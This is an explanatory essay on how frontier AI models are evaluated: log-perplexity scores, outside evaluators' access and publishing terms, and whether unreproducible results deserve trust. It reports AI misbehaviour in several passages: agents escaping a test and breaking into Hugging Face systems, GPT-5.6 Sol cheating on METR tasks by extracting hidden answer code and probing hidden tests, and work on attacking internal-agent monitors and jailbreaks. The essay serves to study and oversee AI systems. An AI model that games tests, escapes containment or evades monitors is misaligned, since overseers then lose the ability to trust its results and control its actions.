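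Outsiders can now try a stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra. It is OpenAI's first public model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in the company's own risk ratings, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). If it also failed on unpublished research questions, that would be better evidence that open-ended research remains difficult for current models, although its safeguards or the choice of harness could still explain the failure.

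### A score on OpenAI's private code

Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measurement that the company had previously kept to itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he gives the log-perplexity of several models on the company's internal codebase. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

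$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1}),$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would score zero. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, *e*^(−*L*) is the typical probability (more exactly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
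|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | productive step-by-step reasoning |
| unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | further abilities that he can't predict |

The essay is the closest thing to official confirmation that OpenAI's internal models are ahead of its released ones. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports that the essay's chart shows a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. Pachocki concedes that the figures help competitors see where OpenAI stands, so the company is less likely to have published them only as advertising.

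Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, in part because the test text is private. The score is also for the base model, the version before OpenAI trains it to follow instructions and reason at length, and customers get only the finished model.

Microsoft is a partial exception. With OpenAI's permission, it scored its own MAI-2 Base model on the same text and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called this access "a special case". Microsoft's test shows that another company could run the evaluation, but Microsoft tested only its own model, so readers still have only OpenAI's word for OpenAI's scores.

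Even if every developer published its log-perplexity, the numbers wouldn't be directly comparable, because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model scores 0.80 with tokens that average four bytes, and another scores 0.70 with tokens that average three. The first model predicts text better despite its higher score, because it needs about 0.29 bits per byte, compared with 0.34 for the second. Microsoft's model divides text the same way as OpenAI's, and Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte in future. Companies would also need to test their models on the same text.

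A larger problem is that log-perplexity is a poor guide to what a model can do. thezvi notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are nearly three years apart. Yet scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose enormously in that time. Log-perplexity didn't reflect that improvement because most of it came from later training and from letting models reason before they answer. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning doesn't lower log-perplexity. He also says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level, so an outsider who learned that a secret model had reached 0.70 still couldn't say what it could do.

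The choice of text could distort the trend too. OpenAI says the held-out sample is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, suspects the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement. If OpenAI's models wrote some of the code in the sample, later models might also predict that code more easily simply because they write in a similar way.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits expressed partly in log-perplexity, and not to pass them until they can monitor their models better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that he set no first limit or date. He attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. METR concluded nearly the opposite about Anthropic, where it thought AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. The two companies may really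 differ, or they may be counting different things. METR saw Anthropic's internal data before reaching its view, but the explanation of OpenAI's progress comes only from OpenAI.

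## What access do outside evaluators get, and is it enough?

METR could estimate how fast Anthropic's unreleased models were improving only because Anthropic let it examine internal data. Developers let a few outside evaluators run tests that ordinary customers can't. Their access ranges from a few days with a nearly finished model to a desk and a company laptop. This can solve some of the problems outside researchers face, such as refusals and missing checkpoints. But the developer normally decides who gets access and for how long, and often has a say in what they publish.

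### Models, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators may do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have.

Black-box access, the lowest level, lets evaluators send inputs and read outputs. Every API customer has a basic form of it. Before release, an evaluator may get a fuller form that includes earlier checkpoints, the model's raw reasoning, or a "helpful-only" version that the developer never trained to refuse. Grey-box access also lets evaluators fine-tune the model and see the probability it gives to each possible next token. With white-box access, they can also inspect and change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Even then, the model's parameters can stay on the developer's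 servers.

Token probabilities can replace a lot of sampling. Suppose a question has a one-word answer, and the model has a 0.1% chance of giving it. An evaluator who asks 100 times will see no correct answer about 90% of the time and will probably conclude that the model doesn't know. An evaluator who can see the probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single query. This works less well for a long answer such as a tax return, because there are too many ways to write a correct return.

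Evaluators need information from the developer to know what they are testing. The developer might share its hidden instructions to the model, the subjects covered in training, the design of its safeguards and its own test results, or it might share very little about each. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is useful, but an evaluator would need the full test records to discover a mistake by the developer.

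Evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run only the tests they already have. They rarely have time to build a harness suited to the new model or to repeat runs that went wrong, so they are more likely to underestimate what the model can do.

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into access levels and match each level to a phrase in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

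| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | black-box, with checkpoints, raw reasoning and versions without refusals | adds fine-tuning and token probabilities | adds activations and custom training objectives |
| Information | hidden instructions, subjects covered in training, brief statements about internal tests | adds test methods and product settings | adds full test reports, contents of datasets and harness design |
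| Time | at least 20 business days | at least 20 business days | more than 20 business days |
| Phrase in the EU code | "best practice" | "the state of the art" | "more innovative" |

The code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but doesn't specify what kind of model access is appropriate. Charnock and colleagues argue that signatories must provide at least AL1, partly because another part of the code requires access to the least restricted versions of a model for monitoring after release. They admit that the code is open to interpretation, so a developer could dispute their reading.

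Developers have often given outside evaluators much less time than the code suggests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK's AISI each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

### From early checkpoints to embedded evaluators

Testing before release became common in 2024 and 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* describes an early agreement between OpenAI and the US institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of o3 and candidates for the final version.

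Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI then gave METR access to their most capable internal-only models, including the raw reasoning, during a one-month assessment for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, where they would see roughly what employees see. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had such access at Anthropic by mid-October. They can use internal systems much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do, but can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to them as they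 would to colleagues.

METR is the only organization in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of outside evaluators. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares their terms with those of other arrangements.

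| Evaluator | Models seen | Time | Who chooses the staff it can question | Who may redact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, testing GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | final checkpoint, "railfree" version | not stated | OpenAI answered a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the report |
| METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | internal models, but not their architecture | not stated | METR, with staff encouraged to talk | Anthropic, in narrow categories |
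| AISI | unreleased models, including GPT-6 Astra | under a week for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not stated | not stated |
| CAISI | unreleased models, several versions of safety filters | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| August 2026 inquiry at OpenAI | no queries to the main model | six days | not stated | OpenAI, any non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints | four months | OpenAI | OpenAI, confidential information |
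| METR at OpenAI (November 2026) | checkpoints from one training run | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Transluce at OpenAI | selected released and unreleased models | six weeks | OpenAI | no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | internals of models in training | not stated | not stated | not stated |

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days of access or allowed white-box tests of a closed model. METR has since spent about eleven weeks on Anthropic's internal data, and Goodfire's work on OpenAI's models is likely to involve some white-box access.

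### Six days at OpenAI

The August inquiry followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the inquiry was the only external investigation of the incident. Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public.

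Mother Jones reports that OpenAI invited the researchers for only two days, then asked them back twice. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was sometimes wrong or hard to understand. More access to records would have helped them little without more time.

The law didn't require OpenAI to do even this much. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 requires developers to report only "critical safety incidents", and defines them too narrowly to cover the break-in.

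### The four assessors of November 2026

OpenAI says the four assessors get some of the internal resources its own researchers have, including checkpoints, source code and training data. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September.

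Critics compared the terms of access with Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

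These limits matter because employees know things that outsiders wouldn't think to ask about. An engineer might tell a colleague over lunch that a checkpoint did far better after someone changed its memory settings, and an evaluator with a fixed list of contacts may never hear of it.

The assessments also have little to do with how capable the models are. Apollo will examine whether a model could secretly work against its developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which the model learns from rewards. Its elicitation experiments are meant to bring out misbehaviour rather than measure capability. Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes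 the choice of assessors but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments.

### Government testers can lose access too

Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI didn't get to test before release. Anthropic launched it for approved partners on 1 September 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic gave comparable American bodies access, and AISI's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the US had access.

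Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed this when ITPro published its article. If the report is right, a foreign government can block access even when a developer would grant it. AISI had still been able to test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

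Evaluators who get access before release may not see the configuration customers will get. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works for all kinds of forbidden requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. Anyone who wants to know whether the fix worked has to rely on OpenAI and the testers it hired. AISI's first results for Claude Mythos Preview had a similar limitation, because they apparently came from an early checkpoint.

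Transformer adds that developers don't have to act on what testers find. This makes late access less useful, because a tester who finds a problem two days before launch can't force a delay.

### What deeper access has turned up

Inside access has already let outside evaluators find flaws that customers could not have found, because customers never come into contact with the systems involved. In early 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Later, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. METR lists new vulnerabilities from both exercises.

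Deep access also helped METR assess four developers in February and March. In its June progress report, METR (2026) says this access let it state a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. It also thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising than assessing one model at its launch. Assessments tied to launches miss any model the developer keeps for internal use.

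Reviewers can learn a lot without testing a model themselves. For its review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. But if the developer hasn't run the right test, documents and interviews can't replace it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR had most of the black-box access in AL1 when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still couldn't settle on a score. According to its June post (METR, 2026), OpenAI provided the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual safeguards), the raw reasoning and a guide to using OpenAI's Codex harness.

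The score in question is the 50% time horizon, the measure METR also used in its comparison of harnesses. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task and *H* is the time horizon, the chance of success is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/H)^{\beta}},$$

where *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *H* the chance is one half. To locate *H* precisely, METR needs results on tasks hard enough for the model to fail fairly often.

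METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

METR tried three rules for counting cheating when it scored Sol, and the choice of rule can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails two and cheats on five. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if the tester discards those five attempts.

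| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failure (METR's standard) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The second interval is very wide because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. Its upper end is more than five years of full-time work.

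METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. The lowest, which counts cheating attempts as failures, is probably too low because Sol might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts probably makes the figure too high if Sol cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. Counting them as successes gives Sol the same credit for reading the answer as for doing the work.

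More access wouldn't have resolved this, since METR already knew about the cheating and could read the model's reasoning. But METR thinks the prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, so rerunning the long tasks with clearer rules and fewer loopholes could bring the three figures closer together.

Although the independent test gave no clear answer, METR still concluded that Sol wasn't far ahead of other models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend and on OpenAI's own results from other benchmarks, which the company had shared with it.

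Time horizons also depend on which tasks METR uses. When it introduced a new set in January 2026, its estimates for the same models changed, rising by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 (METR, 2026). Sol can therefore be compared only approximately with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR estimated at 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025, even if cheating is treated the same way for both.

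### Can data and computing power replace access?

A developer that refuses to let evaluators examine a model's internals might offer them more queries or computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues tested when these would make up for the missing access.

The researchers simulated an auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer the audit question from whatever the auditor can see. They varied how many of the model's layers the probe could see, how many queries it got and how many parameters it had. For each combination, they trained the probe 64 times and measured its performance on new cases. When two combinations did equally well, the auditor could make up for having less of one resource by having more of another.

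| Audit question | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| How much do average predictions differ between two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | more queries and a larger probe |
| Did the developer return the model's real answer, or its answer to another input? | 1,500 small classifiers | more access |
| Is the model's reply a lie? | four language models | access to one hidden layer |

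The first task could be an audit of a bank's loan model. If the model approves 60% of applicants in one group and 45% in another, the gap is 0.15. The auditor can calculate this gap from the model's outputs alone, so they mainly need enough outputs. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

The second task is closer to verifying a developer's claims. An evaluator who queries a model over the internet can't be sure that the answers come from the checkpoint the developer named. In the experiment, the dishonest developer swaps the real answer for a plausible one that the same model gave to a different input. Goyal and colleagues measured how often the probe ranks a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's yes-or-no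 predictions, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it had. Access to the raw score and all the hidden layers raised this to roughly 0.69 on average. The models tested were classifiers that take five numbers as input, so it's unclear how well the method would work on a large language model.

Lie detection showed most clearly how far extra data can make up for less access. A probe given 3,000 conversations but no hidden layers scored 0.90 on the same measure, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe given 100 conversations and one hidden layer. Each further layer added at most 0.01 on average. Mistral, one of the four models, was an exception to both findings.

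The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. With full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. More data often made these results worse, and for one kind of lie more access did too, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to their training examples. An auditor who knew only the 0.99 would be far too confident. (The paper's contour plots also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which makes the probes look somewhat better than a typical run.)

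None of the three tasks measures what a model is capable of, so the exchange rates don't apply to capability tests. In those tests, whether extra queries can replace better access probably depends on why the model doesn't show the ability. Extra queries can be enough when the model solves a hard maths problem once in 500 attempts, but they would not have helped on the biology test that the released gpt-oss always refused to answer.

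### Why developers hold back

Developers limit access partly to protect trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and architecture from its token probabilities. Competitors can also learn from ordinary API access, for example by training their own model on the answers. Embedded evaluators could see far more than API users can.

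An evaluator who works with several developers could also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes proposals to have employees watch evaluators work, and to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both would reduce leaks, but employees may speak less freely with a colleague watching, and evaluators who know only one company have nothing to compare it with.

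Developers also have security reasons to limit access. A version of a model without refusals, or a list of weaknesses in its filters, could help someone plan a cyberattack. Evaluators are also targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Privacy is a narrower concern, because evaluators rarely need records of users' conversations to measure what a model can do. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time, and a month of testing can delay a release.

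Charnock and colleagues think most of these problems are manageable with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised reading rooms. They think developers can clearly provide AL2 today. This seems reasonable for fine-tuning and token probabilities, which developers have provided before. Trade secrets are harder to handle, because interpreting a result may require the information that competitors want. For instance, an evaluator who knew how OpenAI had trained o3-preview on ARC puzzles might have been able to say how much the training raised its score, but perhaps not without revealing the method.

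### Who controls the findings

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Yet Reuters reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own conclusions. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text of reports.

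Ten days later Anthropic announced that it couldn't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

METR published its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol under weaker terms. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it, although METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential information. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the report as formal oversight.

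If developers can block evaluators' reports, even the published ones are weaker evidence. Suppose evaluators examine ten models and find serious problems in four, and developers block two of those four reports. The public sees problems in two of eight models, or 25%, when the true share is 40%. Readers who know that developers can block reports, but not how often they do, can't correct for this bias.

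Apollo's terms at OpenAI deal with part of this problem. OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. But Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

Another safeguard is to let an evaluator read the full text and judge whether the redactions are justified. METR (2026) did this in its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. Readers still don't see the redacted passages, but they have an outside opinion on whether those passages matter.

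Evaluators may also soften their criticism to keep their access, since developers can choose someone else next time, and employees may worry about their own position. Three safety researchers said the November terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. OpenAI had recently fired them, reportedly for sharing information with outside collaborators. They were close to the earlier METR inquiry and know how such work is done, but they also have a grievance.

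METR's record suggests that an evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticize it. In May 2026, METR publicly rejected the reasoning in one of Anthropic's risk reports, and five months later Anthropic gave it more access than it gave any other evaluator. METR also isn't funded by the companies it assesses. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it takes no payment for this work, although developers provide model access and free tokens. Epoch AI's position was more awkward, because OpenAI had paid for its FrontierMath benchmark.

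METR carried out 12 of the 15 model evaluations on its list in partnership with the developer. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. If OpenAI or Anthropic ended its partnership, METR could still test that company's released models, but only with the access any customer gets.

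## Whose results should count when they cannot be reproduced?

Six METR employees can work inside Anthropic, but readers of their findings can't repeat the tests. People who need to use such results follow one of four policies. They test each model in the settings its developer deploys, test all models under one minimal condition, accept only what outsiders can reproduce, or accept developers' claims with less confidence and treat failures in outside tests as lower bounds on what a model can do.

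These policies can give different answers about the same model. Suppose testers who use a simple harness report that a product gets 41 of the 100 tax folders right, and testers who use the developer's harness and settings report 58. The developer then announces 83 for an unreleased version. Someone who insists on reproduction accepts the 41 and the 58 and ignores the 83. Someone who gives less weight to unreproduced claims concludes that the developer can reach at least 58 and may well have something that reaches about 83.

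### The case for each policy

OpenAI argued for its own settings in the ARC-AGI-3 dispute, and Harding and Sharadin offer a philosophical argument for fitting the settings to the model. They distinguish competence, what a model is able to do, from performance, how it does on a given test. A short-sighted accountant who has lost her glasses still knows tax law. Testing her and a sharp-sighted colleague without glasses is less fair than letting her wear them, even though the conditions are identical. Models differ in their training, so they probably also differ in what handicaps them. Harding and Sharadin would therefore have testers look for the conditions in which each model does best, which may not be the ones its developer chose.

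A tester with that much freedom could put the answer in the prompt. To prevent this, Harding and Sharadin propose running many questions under several sets of conditions and discarding every answer that the model doesn't seem to have reached by attempting the task. They credit the model with the ability if the remaining answers are reliably correct under at least one set of conditions. They warn that the result means less when few answers remain. For example, a model that refuses 95 folders and gets the other five right would score 100%.

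ARC Prize is the best-known defender of testing every model under the same minimal condition. HELM, an evaluation framework that Liang and colleagues published in 2022, had a similar policy for prompts. Harding and Sharadin report that it varied other conditions but gave every model the same prompts, because Liang and colleagues regarded prompts as part of the user's behaviour and hoped that future models would all work with the same ones. The best argument for this policy is that nobody can tune the test for one model, so a high score can't be due to a clever adapter. But the ARC-AGI-3 dispute showed that a bare harness can remove something a model learned to rely on.

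The computational linguist Anna Rogers proposed a stricter rule in 2023, when the leading language model, GPT-4, was entirely closed. Willison quotes it in *Closed AI Models Make Bad Baselines*: "That which is not open and reasonably reproducible cannot be considered a requisite baseline." A reviewer who follows this rule can't demand that authors compare their method with GPT-4. Rogers also claimed, more broadly, that closed models "cannot be meaningfully studied". Nobody can find the mistake in a paper about a model that its developer has since changed or withdrawn, or search secret training data for the test questions.

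Researchers can do a lot under Rogers's rule. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles identify more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require the weights. But if Rogers's broader claim were applied to all evidence, it would exclude nearly everything known about the most capable models, including o3-preview's score and AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

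Discounting has no manifesto, but several evaluators practise it. McFadyen and colleagues call their scores a lower bound, and METR relied partly on OpenAI's own benchmark results when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol. The reasoning follows Bayes' rule. If *H* is the hypothesis that a model can do a task and *E* is a new piece of evidence, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\neg H\mid E)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}\times\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \neg H)}.$$

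Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a model has some ability. The developer would announce a success 90% of the time if the model has the ability, and 30% of the time if it doesn't, because of luck, leaked answers or generous marking. An announcement triples the odds, which raises the probability that the model has the ability to 75%. An outsider then tests the model and doesn't find the ability. If the outsider's tools would miss the ability 80% of the time when it is present, the probability falls only to 71%. If they would miss it 10% of the time, the probability falls to 23%.

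*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) is similarly cautious about single questions. It treats a failure as a weakness only when it recurs across a group of similar questions, since a model can fail one because of ambiguous wording, an unlucky run or a fault in extracting the answer.

Deciding how much to discount a result is hard. Two people who disagree about how often a developer announces false successes, or how often an outsider's tools miss a real ability, will draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

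### Weber's gravitational waves

Physicists had a similar argument about failed tests half a century ago. Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, using heavy metal bars that should vibrate when a wave passes. Others built their own detectors and found nothing. Either there were no waves strong enough to detect, or the other detectors weren't good enough.

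The sociologist Harry Collins began following the dispute in 1972 and later named the problem the experimenter's regress. Physicists need a good detector to find out whether the waves exist, but they can't tell whether a detector is good without knowing whether there are waves for it to register. Collins (2018) explains in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that experiments depend on skills nobody can fully write down. The only reliable way to check that an experiment was done properly is to look at its result, which doesn't help when people disagree about what the correct result is.

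By 1975 physicists had reached a consensus that Weber's claim was unsubstantiated. Collins attributes this partly to the negative results and partly to certain scientists, who worked hard to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

Allan Franklin, a historian of physics, thinks Weber's critics simply had better evidence. According to his account in Nautilus' *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, one of their objections was that Weber had found coincidences between two detectors in data taken four hours apart. A gravitational wave would reach both detectors at almost the same moment, so these coincidences suggested that Weber's method could find signals where there were none.

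Franklin also argues that calibration can break the circle. *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider* (Perovic, 2017) summarises the argument that calibration lets physicists validate an instrument independently of how they interpret its results. For example, they can apply an electrical pulse of known strength to a metal-bar detector and see whether it registers the pulse. If it doesn't, it would probably miss a similar wave too.

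Collins replies that an electrical pulse is only a stand-in for a gravitational wave. Weber could have defended his claim for longer by denying that the two affect a bar in the same way. Collins argues that calibration settles a dispute only if both sides accept the stand-in. He doesn't think that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible.

A result that cannot be reproduced can also be checked with an independent instrument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* cites the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two microscopes that work on different physical principles showed the same pattern of dots by error.

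Before physicists detected gravitational waves in September 2015, colleagues had secretly inserted fake events into their data to test whether the team would find them. Collins first thought the real signal was another false alarm, but within three days he believed it. Physicists have since agreed that the waves are there, so they can judge a detector partly by whether it finds them.

### How well the regress fits AI

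Weber's critics had to build their own detectors, and any difference from his could explain why they found nothing. Outsiders who test a released model have less of this problem, because the developer can serve the same checkpoint to everyone, and that favours Franklin. According to a commenter on *How far behind are open models*, the US government's testers at CAISI measured GPT-5.5 at 79% on ARC-AGI-2, while ARC Prize got 85%, and they measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 63%, compared with about 69% officially. CAISI's score was about six points lower both times, so the cause is probably a difference in settings. If the two organisations exchanged their settings and changed one at a time, they could find out which setting was responsible.

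The developer alone controls access to an unreleased model, which supports Collins's argument. For example, Epoch AI's test of the released o3 on FrontierMath couldn't show that OpenAI's higher score for an unreleased version was wrong. Outside researchers were in one respect worse off than Weber's critics, who could at least build a bar detector to his design.

The experimenter's regress can arise in elicitation even when everyone has the same model. A failed test shows that a model lacks an ability only if the tester elicited it well, and the clearest sign of good elicitation is that the ability appears. Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models provide the calibration that Franklin recommends, because the researchers know in advance which ability is hidden. Collins's reply to Franklin also applies here, since a password may be a poor stand-in for whatever hides an ability in an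 ordinary model.

Calibration also works for false alarms, as when Stanislav Fort tested his models on the repaired FreeBSD code.

The regress doesn't arise in the same way for a mathematical proof, a working exploit or any other output that an outsider can check without access to the model.

### Believing what one cannot check

Much of physics would not satisfy Rogers's rule. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) describes an experiment on short-lived particles whose report lists 99 authors. The experiment was part of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. The equipment took about 50 person-years to build, and the data took about 50 more to collect. Five groups went through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. No single author could have done all of this, and many wouldn't have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the report.

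Hardwig concludes that people can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence themselves, as long as they have good reasons to think that someone else has it. He observes that scientists rarely repeat each other's experiments unless the result is important and something about it seems fishy. Otherwise they rely on each other's work, as a patient relies on a doctor.

This supports giving some weight to a developer's unreproducible results. But the 99 physicists came from more than a dozen institutions, and one of them expected another group to have a better measurement within three years. The staff who test an unreleased model usually all work for the company that plans to sell it, and nobody outside the company can repeat their tests.

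Hardwig accepts that people may refuse to defer to experts who have a stake in the outcome. He notes that such objections matter more to a layperson than to the experts' peers, because peers can test an argument on its merits whatever the motives behind it. Outside AI researchers may know as much about language models as the developer's staff, but without access to the model they have to judge the developer's claims much as a layperson would.

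### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can choose between two experts who contradict each other. He suggests looking at how well each answers the other's arguments, whether further experts agree, how other experts rate the two, what interests might bias each, and how often each has been right before.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* contrasts this approach with judging the disputed question directly, which is usually hopeless for a novice. Outside AI researchers can sometimes use both methods. They can check OpenAI's proofs themselves, but they need something like Goldman's tests to assess its claims about how the model produced them.

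Goldman illustrates the possible influence of interests with a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. Of the studies that nonprofit organisations paid for, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for. The companies' researchers need not have lied, because the companies may have sponsored studies mainly of their more promising drugs. AI developers can similarly choose which benchmarks and settings to publish. OpenAI objected to ARC Prize's harness when it made OpenAI's model look weak, but would have had little reason to investigate a harness that made the model look strong.

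Outsiders also have interests. AISLE, Semgrep and Vidoc Security all sell security services, and several of Chatbot Arena's critics work for a company that competes in its ranking. Developers don't always exaggerate. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how much AI research was speeding up. Readers should ask what a developer gains from a claim before deciding whether to adjust it up or down.

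An expert's past performance is probably the best of Goldman's tests, though judging it seems to require the novice to know the right answers. Goldman replies that some answers become obvious with time. Few people can work out today whether Santa Fe will have a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it does. In AI, a later release, a better harness or an expert's correction can likewise show whether an earlier claim was right.

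| Claim or test result | What other evidence showed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: o3 solves over 25% of FrontierMath | customers never got that configuration, but GPT-5 scored 29% within ten months |
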